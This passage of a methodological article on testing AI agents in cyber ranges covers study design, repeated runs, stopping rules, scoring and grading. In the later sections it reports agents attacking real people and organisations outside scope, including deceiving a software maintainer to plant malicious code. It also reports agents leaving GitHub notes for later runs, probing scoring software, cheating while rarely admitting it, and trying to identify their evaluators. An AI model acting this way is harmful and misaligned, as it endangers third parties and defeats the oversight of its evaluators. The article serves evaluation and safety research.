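The agents may have improved these teams' rankings, or good teams may have adopted agents sooner. Hack The Box accepts that it cannot tell which from the figures. The median solve came 26 hours into the competition in 2024 and 13.8 hours in 2026, but Hack The Box cautions that the challenges, the participants and their tools all changed in between. The number of teams that solved everything rose from two to 15 over the same period, which is hard to interpret for the same reasons.

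The company's chief executive, Haris Pylarinos, went further and said that human judgement and technical skill become more important as agents improve. That may be true, but the figures show only which teams use agents. Because the company trains people, it also has an interest in this conclusion.

An earlier event, the NeuroGrid contest of November 2025, set teams with AI and teams without it the same 36 challenges.

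| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Solve rate, all teams | 3.2 times as high with AI |
| Solve rate, top 5% | 1.69 times as high with AI |
| Speed of the best teams | 3 to 4 times as fast with AI |
| Most challenges solved, human-only team | 36 of 36 |
| Most challenges solved, team with AI | 32 of 36 |

Both groups faced the same challenges, but the teams themselves may have differed. Pogorelec gives no team numbers and mentions no random assignment. If teams chose whether to use agents, self-selection alone could produce a gap of this size. For example, 100 strong teams might solve 60% of the challenges and 900 weaker ones 10%, with or without agents. If 40 of the strong teams and 20 of the weaker ones use agents, the users average 43% and the rest average 13%, a ratio of 3.3.

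The smaller ratio among the top 5% fits this explanation, since those teams are more alike. However, comparing only high scorers also tends to shrink a real effect, because every team in that group had to do well to be included.

The human team's perfect score is a poor guide to human teams in general. No team with AI solved more than 32 challenges, so if the ratio of 1.69 refers to the average number solved, the human teams in the top 5% averaged at most 32/1.69, or about 19. The best score also depends on how many teams entered. If 900 human-only teams and 100 teams with AI were equally good, the best team would be human-only 90% of the time.

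### Drawing lots for AI access

Random assignment would prevent self-selection, because strong teams would be as likely to play without AI as with it. But Crossed Swords has too few headquarters for simple random assignment to work well. With two headquarters, as in 2025, the one randomly given AI would have a 50% chance of being the better one even without it.

An exercise with 16 teams, like Locked Shields in 2026, could give AI to eight of them. By the same formula as for average milestone scores, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations between the two groups. A difference that large would lift an average team above roughly nine in ten of the others, and the exercise would probably miss a smaller one.

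A better design switches AI access between phases. Half the teams, chosen by lot, would have AI in the first phase and the other half in the second, so each team is compared with itself. The difference between a team's two phases has a standard deviation √(2(1 − ρ)) times that of a single phase, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. If ρ is 0.7, the multiplier is 0.77. With 16 teams and 80% power, the smallest detectable difference is then about 2.8 × 0.77/√16, or 0.54 standard deviations. Two headquarters could also provide several comparisons each this way, but the result would apply mainly to those two.

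Because everyone would have AI for half of the time, this arrangement also answers the most likely objection from participating countries, which send people to Tallinn to practise with AI and would resent a week without it.

The main weakness is that effects carry over from one phase to the next. A password that an agent steals in the first phase still works in the second, when the team is not supposed to have AI. Organisers could use separate targets in each phase, or treat the first phase alone as a cleaner but smaller experiment. Some operators would also break the rules and consult a chatbot on their own phones. The usual remedy is to analyse every team according to the AI access it was assigned by lot, whatever it did, because moving the rule-breakers to the other group would bring back self-selection. Graders should not know which teams had AI, and the white cell should record any help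 it gives.

### Replaying the same network with agents alone

Drawing lots would let organisers measure what AI adds to the operators' work. To measure the operators' own contribution, organisers could save the network before the exercise and have the same agents attack it afterwards without human help. They would need to release the same injects at the same times, as well as meet the usual conditions for repeated runs.

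They could also save the network's state at important handovers. Suppose an agent gets stuck at a firewall, and an operator takes over and gets through. After the exercise, they could run the agent 50 times from that saved state without the operator. If no run gets through, the exact 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate is 0% to 7.1%, and the operator's help was probably decisive. If 30 get through, the agent was probably unlucky in the exercise, and the operator may only have saved time.

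At the median cost per run, fifty runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost $8,400. They would use about 3.7 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the 300 billion NATO used in its busiest month so far with OpenAI's models.

The human defenders are harder to reproduce. Replaying their recorded actions would make little sense once an agent took a different route, and removing the defenders would make the network easier to attack. Organisers could have an AI defender guard part of the network in both the exercise and the replays, and limit the comparison to that part. People would still attack and defend the rest of the network, but there would be no replay of those attacks for comparison.

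## Operating a range for many runs

Military cyber exercises are held on fixed dates. Locked Shields has its rehearsal in March and its main event in April, and thousands of people have to keep those days free. Engineers are on hand to fix any server that fails. If the organisers want another attempt, they have to wait a year.

For repeated runs, an evaluator chooses the model, harness, scenario and number of runs, and software starts a run whenever a copy of the range is free, including at night and on weekends. Each additional run then takes hardly any staff time. But nobody may be watching when a server fails or an agent does something strange, so the evaluator has to automate much of what the green team and white cell do by hand during an exercise.

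### The life cycle of a run

Each run starts with building the range from configuration files that list every machine, software version, account and firewall rule. The files produce the same range each time, whereas someone who sets up 20 machines by hand will eventually forget a setting. They also let evaluators identify exactly which version of the range produced a result. But any mistake in the files is reproduced too, as happened with the router on Zero Energy.

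An automatic health check then confirms that the services respond and that the firewalls block what they should. A stronger check uses two dummy attackers: a script that follows the known solution, which should always succeed, and an agent that does nothing, which should never succeed. A range without a planted route has no known solution to script, so its builders can only check the parts separately. In July 2026, AISI published a case study in which it used AI models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. The same approach might help with such ranges.

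Each run gets its own isolated copy of the range. Meta's *Autonomous Offensive Cyber Operations*, instructions for an earlier and much simpler test, recommends using each pair of attacking and target machines only once, so that every run starts from a known good state. Copying a larger range for each run takes more hardware. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises hosted ranges that customers can deploy in many copies at once.

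Throughout the run, software should copy the transcript, network traffic and machine logs to storage outside the range. An agent with administrative control can delete logs on the machines it has taken over, and a crash can destroy any data left to be collected at the end.

Finally, the software destroys the copy and builds a new one for the next run. Cleaning the old copy would be quicker, but it would require knowing everything the agent had changed.

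### How one run can affect the next

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding an administrator's password in each run, and the password always leads to success. If the agent saves the password in a file that the reset doesn't delete, every later run succeeds too. Run j succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9ʲ, and the average success rate over ten runs is 41% instead of 10%.

An agent can leave material outside the range that a reset does not remove. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which agents had access to the internet. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. To keep such runs independent, evaluators would have to block agents from posting online or remove their posts before the next run.

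The test environment can also contain traces of earlier work. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (isolated environments for running an agent's actions) had identified the institute by name. It also inferred the identity of one operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research, despite countermeasures. An agent that can learn this much might also find hints about earlier runs.

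Simultaneous runs can affect each other without exchanging any information. If 14 copies of the range share a few physical servers, one agent's heavy password-guessing can slow the other 13 networks, so that scans time out and agents with a time limit get less done. If evaluators do 42 runs in three batches of 14 and the results within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3. The 42 runs then give about as much information as 18 independent ones.

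More hardware reduces this problem. Evaluators can also mix the models within each batch, much as Nyberg's team mixed the order of its defenders, so that a slowdown affects all the models.

### Why AISI chose virtual machines

Environments built from containers are the easiest to copy and destroy. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the core of the host's operating system, so it starts in seconds and uses little memory. AISI nevertheless decided against containers for its cyber ranges, for reasons Ghanem explained in February 2025.

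A typical hacking puzzle consisted of a handful of containers on a flat network, where each could see all the others, so one scan showed an agent nearly everything on it. The containers also usually ran Linux, while AISI wanted to test attacks on corporate networks, which rely heavily on Windows. Engineers could have added software that approximates firewalls between containers, but according to Ghanem, they would still have struggled to run other operating systems and to monitor the network as a real defender would.

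AISI instead used physical servers running a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, so a range can combine Windows computers, Linux servers and firewalls in almost any layout. AISI could also install old software with known vulnerabilities fairly safely. The team was exploring tools such as Vagrant, which builds virtual machines from a written description and so provides the record of the build that repeated runs need.

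Virtual machines, however, use more memory and take longer to start. Nesting them also led AISI to switch off some Windows protections on Zero Energy. Staffing is another obstacle. Ghanem pointed out that the people who can build a convincing company network are mostly busy defending real ones.

Some of this work has since become easier to share. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a set of tools for isolating agents that AISI released in August 2025. In June 2026, AISI published an Engineering Playbook, which made parts of its research software public. SpecterOps now offers dozens of ready-made scenarios, so a new evaluator may be able to rent scenarios instead of building them, as AISI had to.

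Ghanem's objections to containers in 2025 were mainly about realism. An evaluator choosing between the two technologies now also has to consider whether the agent could escape. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of containers.

### What 42 runs cost

Telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes about 42 runs per model. The table estimates the time and cost of that many runs from the medians on Zero Energy.

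| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per run | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Range time for 42 runs | 647 hours | 1,789 hours |
| Model use for 42 runs | $7,056 | $18,018 |
| Duration on 14 copies | 46 hours | 128 hours |
| Copies needed to finish in four days | 7 | 21 |

Four days is a realistic deadline, because AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took that long and Ghanem said the time for testing a model before release is often short. With one copy of the range, AISI could have completed only about six typical runs in that time.

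These totals are rough because they assume every run takes the median time. If nine runs take 15 hours and one takes 60, the median is 15 hours but the average is 19.5, and the average determines the bill. Failed runs can be especially expensive, since stuck agents tend to use their whole budget. Resets and health checks also add time. If the evaluator waits for all 14 runs to finish before starting the next batch, the other 13 copies sit idle until the slowest run ends. Starting a new run on each copy as soon as it is free avoids most of this delay.

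The cost of building the range is separate. If four engineers worked full-time on Zero Energy for the five months that Constantin reported, at an invented rate of $15,000 a month each, the range cost $300,000. That is about $7,100 per run over 42 runs, or about $710 over 420. Each extra run adds only $168 in model use.

Cutting the number of runs from 42 to 12 would save about $5,000, less than 2% of the assumed building cost. It makes little sense to spend five months building a range and then economise on the runs that make the result precise. Server costs might increase the saving somewhat, but renting a copy of the range would have to cost several hundred dollars an hour before the cost of 30 more runs came close to that of construction.

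If models soon solve the range every time, its fixed cost is spread over fewer useful comparisons. With exercises, much of the cost recurs, because the organisers have to bring everyone back even if they reuse last year's network.

### When to stop a series of runs

To save money, an evaluator might run an agent only until it first succeeds. This is a sensible way to find out whether the agent can complete the attack at all. If the true success rate is 10%, the first success takes ten runs on average.

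However, the result is a poor estimate of the success rate. One in ten of these series would succeed on the first run, giving a rate of 100%. Another 9% would stop after two runs, giving 50%. Long series give low rates, but not low enough to offset these high ones, so the average is too high. For a true rate p, the average reported rate is p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 10% this is 26%, and at p = 30% it is 52%.

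The data are still usable if the evaluator reports the stopping rule. For example, if the evaluator stops at the first success and it comes on the fourth run, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate, allowing for that rule, is 0.6% to 70.8%. Reporting this interval is more honest than reporting a success rate of 25%.

It is better to stop once the estimate is precise enough, whatever the results so far. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduced optstop, a free tool from AISI that does this. It calculates a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, for each task and for each combination of model and set of tasks. Its precision rule ends sampling when the interval is narrower than a chosen width. The paper's main test used a 97% interval and a width of 5 percentage points.

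The second rule, stabilisation, ends sampling when the interval has almost stopped narrowing, even if it is still too wide for the precision rule. Pilditch presents this as a fallback for cases where reaching the target width would take impractically many attempts. It is a reasonable way to control costs, but a stable interval can still be wide. The forty-first run narrows an interval by only about 1%, however uncertain the result still is.

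Optstop also has a safeguard for rare successes. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the unmultiplied interval has to shrink to 1 percentage point instead of 5. In a simplified version with a flat prior, an agent that never succeeds would get about 420 attempts instead of about 80. The safeguard also makes the stabilisation rule stricter.

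Pilditch tested optstop on nine combinations of score type and performance level, using public benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. Each had about 200 questions with ten attempts per question. The software completed all the attempts and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Optstop would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and the average score would have changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The safeguard was never triggered because even the weakest model scored about 5%, though Pilditch tested it separately.

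Savings on cyber ranges would probably be much smaller. UK AISI acknowledges that a design with fewer attempts has less to cut, but says each attempt saved may be expensive. If the true success rate on one range is 50%, getting a 97% interval 5 points wide takes about 1,900 runs, which would cost over $300,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, so the evaluator would have to accept a wider interval. At a width of 30 points, the simplified version would stop after 11 straight successes, but would need about 50 runs if half of them succeeded.

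Running copies in parallel also limits the savings. AISI's *Early Stopping* explains how such rules work in Inspect, AISI's testing software. Inspect checks the rule before each attempt and, if the rule applies, skips the attempt and logs it. The rule therefore saves nothing on the 14 runs already in progress.

Parallel runs can also bias the results. Because successful runs often finish before failed ones, the first five results from a batch of 14 may contain too many successes. Evaluators can avoid this by waiting for the whole batch to finish before applying the rule. Pilditch also requires tasks to be run in random order, since a series that began with the easy tasks could stop before reaching the hard ones.

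### Unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs

In August, AISI reported on a comparison of two ranges using seven models. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions outside the task against real people or organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

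If each run has an 8.2% chance of such behaviour (10/122), the chance of seeing none in n runs is 0.918ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% after about 35 runs. With ten runs, the usual number on The Last Ones, it is 43%.

The rate varied widely between models. AISI attributes two of the 19 actions to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
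|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 104 |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | unknown |

The runs were not independent, because later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. The ten runs may therefore amount to only a few separate occurrences, and the figures in the last column are rough guides.

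A misconfigured prompt also contributed in a number of runs by making the task seem impossible to solve without going out of scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage this behaviour, but some agents behaved this way even with the right instructions. The rate therefore cannot be applied to ordinary use, or even to a corrected version of the same test.

A simulated internet lets evaluators study this behaviour without exposing real people to it. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such tests can be long enough to measure even fairly rare behaviour.

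### Watching and halting unattended runs

The unsanctioned activity began on Saturday 25 July, and AISI discovered it the following Tuesday morning, after general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, so most of the delay was in detecting the activity. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran.

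A similar problem arose at the testing company Irregular on 29 July. According to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, a misconfiguration gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet, and they attacked a real site that they mistook for part of the test. OpenAI then said it would review outside testers' requests for internet access and their conditions for stopping a run.

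A rare action is more likely to appear when there are more runs. An action that occurs in 1% of runs has a 34% chance of appearing at least once in 42 runs. More runs therefore make rare actions easier to measure, but if the action affects real people, each additional run adds to the danger.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and redesigned evaluations. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises testers to use passwords and other credentials that expire quickly, and to rehearse emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. This seems right, since an evaluator who has switched off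 a model's safeguards to measure its full ability cannot also rely on them to contain it.

Frequent automatic halts can damage the measurement. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm each hour would interrupt about 14% of 15.4-hour runs, or about six of 42. Instead of halting the run, a hypervisor can pause the virtual machines while someone on call reads the transcript. If the alarm was false, the run can continue, as long as the pause does not count towards its time limit and has not broken any connections.

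If the alarm was real, the run should end, and the evaluator should report it as a separate outcome. Dropping such runs could inflate the success rate, because stuck agents may be more likely to leave the permitted network. Suppose 20 of 42 runs succeed, 16 fail and the monitor halts six. The success rate is 56% if the halted runs are left out. Of all 42 runs, 48% succeeded within the rules and 14% were halted for breaking them.

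## Designing scenarios and scores for comparison

Software can repeat a scenario only as precisely as someone has written it down. Exercise scenarios leave the white cell to decide during play when to release an event, whom to help and what counts as success. For repeated runs, the designers have to make those decisions in advance.

### Converting an exercise scenario

An exercise brief might tell the red team to put a company's payroll system under pressure. Repeated runs need an exact starting point and goal. For example, the agent might start with one clerk's password and have to copy this month's payroll file to a simulated server outside the company. Ghanem said AISI's ranges assume the attacker is already inside, because there are many ways to get in and AISI was more interested in what happens next. This saves effort, but the first break-in goes unmeasured, as it did on Zero Energy.

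The office workers and defenders need fixed behaviour too. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a private set of attack scenarios, includes simulated employees who respond to attempts to trick them, with caution that depends on their role. A language model playing the employees can hold a believable conversation, but its replies can vary between trials, and updating the model changes the scenario. A script repeats exactly but cannot handle an unexpected question. A reasonable compromise is to script everyone except the employees the agent can talk to.

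Injects take more work. In an invented example, a red team has stolen a clerk's password. In mid-afternoon, the white cell has the clerk report a strange login and the help desk resets the password, so that the organisers can see whether the attackers have prepared another way back in.

| Decision | In the exercise | In repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| When the reset happens | When the white cell thinks the red team is ready | 20 minutes after the clerk's account first opens the payroll server |
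| What happens | Staff change the password | A script sets a new random password and closes the clerk's sessions |
| The attacker never reaches the server | Staff drop the inject or release it anyway | No reset, and the log records "not reached" |
| The attacker already controls all accounts | Staff improvise | The script tries once and logs whether it worked |
| The attacker asks the help desk for the new password | A staff member plays the help desk | A fixed reply refuses |
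| Whether the attacker recovered | An observer's opinion | The server log shows new access within two hours |

The designers could instead trigger the reset by time, say three hours into the run. A fast agent might then have finished already, while a slow one might not have used the password yet. Triggering it by the state of the network tests agents at the same point in the attack, but only those that get that far. Suppose model A reaches the payroll server in nine of ten runs and recovers from the reset in four, while model B reaches it in three and recovers in two. B's recovery rate is 67% and A's is 44%, but B's three runs may be ones where the attack had gone unusually well. To compare recovery alone, testers can start every run from a copy of the network saved just before the reset.

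The designers need a rule for anything else the white cell would decide during a live exercise, such as what happens if the agent crashes a server it needs. In repeated runs, leaving the server broken is usually better, because a real attacker would face the same consequence.

Converting an exercise into agent trials can also remove information that a human team would have got by asking. *VAST* (Wan, 2026) describes a range that three models failed in all 18 runs. When Wan added a list of installed software modules to a directory the agents could read, they succeeded in all 18. A stuck human team would probably have opened a ticket. Agents have no white cell to ask, so the designers have to check that they can discover everything they need, or a gap in the scenario will look like a lack of skill.

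### One hand-built network or many variants

A designer who builds a network by hand can give it a coherent story. Ghanem's example is a PDF in one part that reveals how other parts are laid out. Tools that generate networks usually draw attack steps from a pool and combine them, which makes such connections hard to include. Ghanem also noted a lack of substantial false leads in hacking puzzles and training ranges. If every clue is useful, an agent that follows up whatever it finds first will do better than it would on a real network.

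Generated networks are much easier to produce in large numbers. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) began with 239 real vulnerabilities. AI agents attacked each one separately and recorded what access the attack needed and gave. The software then linked attacks when one gave the access the next one needed. For example, an attack that only lets the intruder read files cannot lead into one that requires running commands. Of 1,840 candidate networks, 1,148 passed a test in which an agent carried out the whole attack. Setting up a candidate and attacking it for the first time took 16 minutes on average.

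These 1,148 ranges contain 287 different attack chains, each placed in four networks of different sizes. Because the attack stays the same, comparing the four networks helps measure how much the surroundings matter. Claims about other attacks depend more on the number of chains than on the number of ranges, and all the chains use the same five basic layouts. The test kept only chains that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could complete within an hour using instructions for each step, so it probably removed some difficult but valid chains along with the broken ranges. Even so, the agents that Jiang and colleagues later tested failed to finish 24.5% to 47.0% of the attacks in which they had broken into the first machine.

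Variants that differ only on the surface add even less. A designer can change a scenario's setting from a bank to a hospital by changing the names, without changing the attack. Wan therefore counts the 1,387 versions of the *VAST* scenarios separately from the 81 configurations behind them and the 72 families of vulnerability (62 if similar families are grouped). Wan also withdrew seven configurations after a code inspection showed that they did not run the attack they were supposed to contain.

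A sensible mix would be several hand-built networks, each with variants that change passwords, addresses and the location of the data. The variants of one network should together count as close to one scenario in the effective sample size.

### Leaked solutions

Surface changes are more useful against memorised answers. An agent that has learned a published password gains nothing from it if the password changes in each run, but an agent that has learned the route still benefits. Wan therefore treats such changes as a precaution, not as proof that nothing leaked.

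Some test designers avoid public material. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI tools for security testing, notes that one project excluded the Hack The Box platform because players have published so many solutions. Other designers measure how much leaked solutions in the training data affect results. *CyberGym* (2025) compared four models' results on tasks from before and after their training cutoffs and found that leakage had a limited effect. This comparison assumes that the earlier and later tasks are equally hard. Testing an older model whose training ended before either set can help check this, because leakage cannot explain any gap in its results.

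After its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, the public test based on browser vulnerabilities, OpenAI was concerned about leakage and built an internal set from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it unlikely that memory explains all of its lead. But outsiders cannot check a private set. Publishing one variant and keeping the others private would let them inspect the design without revealing the answers to the private variants.

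### Keeping an old range unchanged

When models solve a range every time, testers need a harder one, and results on the new range cannot be compared directly with earlier results. According to Thesis9, AISI acknowledges that it cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges.

Testers can make scores from two ranges comparable by running the same models on both. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs on the old range and 50% on the new one. Its log-odds are 2.2 and 0, so the new range is harder by 2.2. If a later model succeeds in 80% of runs on the new range, its log-odds are 1.4. Adding 2.2 gives expected log-odds of 3.6 on the old range, or a success rate of about 97%. This assumes that both ranges require a similar mix of skills, which testers can check by running the later model on the old range.

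Linking scores from the old and new ranges requires models that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on both, because a record of 0 in 10 or 12 in 12 gives only a limit on a model's success rate. The old range also has to stay exactly as it was, including its outdated software, and at least some runs should use the old harness.

Experts can also rate difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for rating whole scenarios with many stages. Such ratings need to be checked against results, because both models Irregular tested on FrontierCyber did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones.

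The US Department of Energy describes a test platform, Stormbreaker, that can make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. This finds a model's limit quickly, but a single failure may be due to chance. A model with a 90% success rate at each of five levels has a 41% chance of failing at least once, so testers would need several runs at each level.

### Choosing what to score

| Score | What it measures | Main weakness |
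|---|---|---|
| Final goal | How often the whole attack succeeds | Ignores near misses |
| Milestones | How far the agent gets | Steps differ in difficulty |
| Time | How long defenders would have to respond | Depends on server speed |
| Cost | What an attacker would pay | Changes with prices |
| Detection | How often monitoring would reveal the attack | Depends on the alert rules |
| Damage | What the victim would lose | Someone has to put a value on losses |

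Detection results are most useful when combined with whether the agent reached its final goal. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 40 runs, and 15 of those successes set off a serious alert in the first hour. A company with nobody watching at night would face the full 50% success rate, while one that reliably acts on such alerts within minutes would face something closer to 12.5%. Simulated office workers set off alerts too, so testers should run the range without an attacker to count the alerts that occur anyway.

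The range has to record an attack's effects to score damage. Ghanem criticised hacking puzzles for checking only whether the player found a flag. A range can also check whether data left the network or an attacker changed how a simulated industrial controller behaved.

Locked Shields combines many scores into a weighted total. Averaging these totals over repeated runs can reward inconsistency. Under the 2018 uptime curve, a defender with 90% uptime in each of two runs averages 501 points on a service worth 1,000. A defender with 100% uptime in one run and 80% in the other averages 626 points, even though its average uptime is the same.

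Total scores also depend on which opportunities each run gave the agent. An agent that never triggers the password reset cannot earn points for recovering from it, and scoring that item as zero would make it look like a failed recovery. Testers should therefore report each component separately and choose one main score in advance. If a sponsor insists on a total, publishing the components lets readers try other weights.

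### Checking a goal without knowing the route

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the test records a success if and only if the agent succeeded. The misconfigured router on Zero Energy was a problem of task validity, while a goal check that an agent can pass without reaching the goal lacks outcome validity.

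Designers can check an outcome without knowing how an agent will reach it. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that tests with known solutions are repeatable but limited to routes that someone planted or documented. Searching for flaws in live products avoids that limit, but the results depend on timing and luck, and a disclosed flaw can't serve as a fresh test. FrontierCyber therefore brings real products into a controlled setting and gives the agent a goal that testers can verify.

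In the payroll scenario, software could write a new random code into the file before each run. If that code arrives at the outside server, the agent has copied this run's file. A code saved from an earlier run would fail the check. Like the logs, the checking software has to be outside the network, where the agent cannot alter it.

Designers can test the check even if they know of no attack route. An engineer with the administrator's password copies the file out, which should count as a success. A run should fail if nothing happens or if the engineer only reports having copied the file. Milestones don't have to depend on a particular route either. Designers can list states that most successful attacks would pass through, such as gaining a second employee's account or controlling a first server, rather than the expected steps.

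### Graders who do not know the model

Automatic checks cannot determine whether the agent stayed within the rules or why it got stuck. That requires reading the transcripts, and with hundreds of long runs, AI models will do much of the reading. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a test of agents on research tasks, uses one agent to compute the scores and another to look for attempts to game them. It also checks the second agent against human judgement.

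Graders should not know which model produced a transcript, and they should read the transcripts in random order. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety contest. A script showed that Schipper's standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. If a grader reads all of model A's transcripts before model B's, a drift like that will look like a difference between the models.

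At least two graders should read some of the same transcripts, so that testers can measure agreement. Simple percentages are misleading when most runs are clean. Suppose two graders each flag ten of 100 transcripts for rule-breaking, and six of those are the same. They agree on 92 transcripts, but two graders who flagged 10% at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

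(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the graders agreed on only six of the 14 transcripts that at least one of them flagged, which is too few to treat either grader's list as correct. They should discuss the disagreements, clarify the rule and grade a new sample.

### Runs in which the agent cheats

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the scoring software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates.

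| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If every model had about 475 independent runs, chance could explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but not the gap between the highest and lowest rates. The rates count attempts to cheat, and AISI's staff read transcripts to make sure cheating has not inflated its published results.

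An AI monitor counted the cheating runs. AISI tested the monitor against cases that people had found by hand and calls the rates lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some attempts. The rates are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare. For example, if the monitor caught 80% of cheating runs and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones, a reported rate of 12.6% would correspond to a true rate of (12.6 − 5)/(80 − 5), or about 10%.

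Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for monitoring it, because models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was often no help either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote none for 87% of its cheating actions. Reviewers therefore need to examine the commands an agent ran as well as its explanations.

The way testers count these runs can greatly change a result. METR (2026) used three methods to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate.

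| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. It can also inflate the success rate if agents cheat more when they are stuck, as can leaving out runs that a monitor halts. When a configuration error made one AISI test impossible to solve, the model even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

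For a cyber range, the best default seems to be counting a run as a failure if its success depended on a forbidden step, provided the scope is clear. An unexpected route through the simulated company's network still counts as a success because a real attacker could use it, but a route through the scoring software does not, since real companies don't have that software. Some agents will try something forbidden, gain nothing from it and then reach the goal properly. AISI's monitor labels individual actions as well as whole runs, which helps reviewers decide whether a success depended on the forbidden step.

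### What to fix before the first run

With six scores and three ways to treat cheating, an analyst could compare two models in 18 ways. If the models were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 60%. The comparisons overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The analyst can avoid this inflated false-positive rate by choosing one main comparison in advance.

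The plan should also cover the hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that changing a test's computing resources could shift scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models.

Testers will need some pilot runs to find mistakes, and those runs should not count towards the results. They can then publish the plan with a date. If the scenario is private, they can publish a digital fingerprint of its files, which would no longer match if anyone changed the files. The table applies this to the payroll scenario, with invented results for models A and B.

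| Item | Fixed before the first run | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Version 1.0, new passwords each run | No changes |
| Starting access | One clerk's password, no real internet | Same in all 84 runs |
| Goal | This run's code reaches the outside server | Reached in 14 runs by A, 29 by B |
| Event | Password reset 20 minutes after first access to the payroll server | Triggered in 24 runs for A, 33 for B |
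| Defender | Isolates a machine after two serious alerts | Acted in 30 runs for A, 27 for B |
| Set-up | Same harness and server resources for both models | No changes |
| Limits | 100 million tokens or 24 hours | Stopped 26 runs by A, 12 by B |
| Number of runs | 42 per model, in random order | 42 each |
| Server faults | Report the run and replace it | One replaced for A, two for B |
| Cheating | Counts as a failure if the success depended on it | One run by A, four by B |
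| Transcript review | Two graders who do not know the model | Kappa 0.81 |
| Main score | Success rate with exact 95% interval | A 31% (17.6% to 47.1%), B 60% (43.3% to 74.4%) |
| Comparison | Fisher's exact test, 5% threshold | p = 0.02 |

The plan can also require reporting the results under the other two ways of treating cheating. Leaving out the runs with cheating would give A 13 successes in 41 runs (32%) and B 25 in 38 (66%). Counting them as successes would give A 33% and B 69%. B leads by a wide margin under each rule, so the choice of rule affects the estimate of B's success rate but not which model did better.
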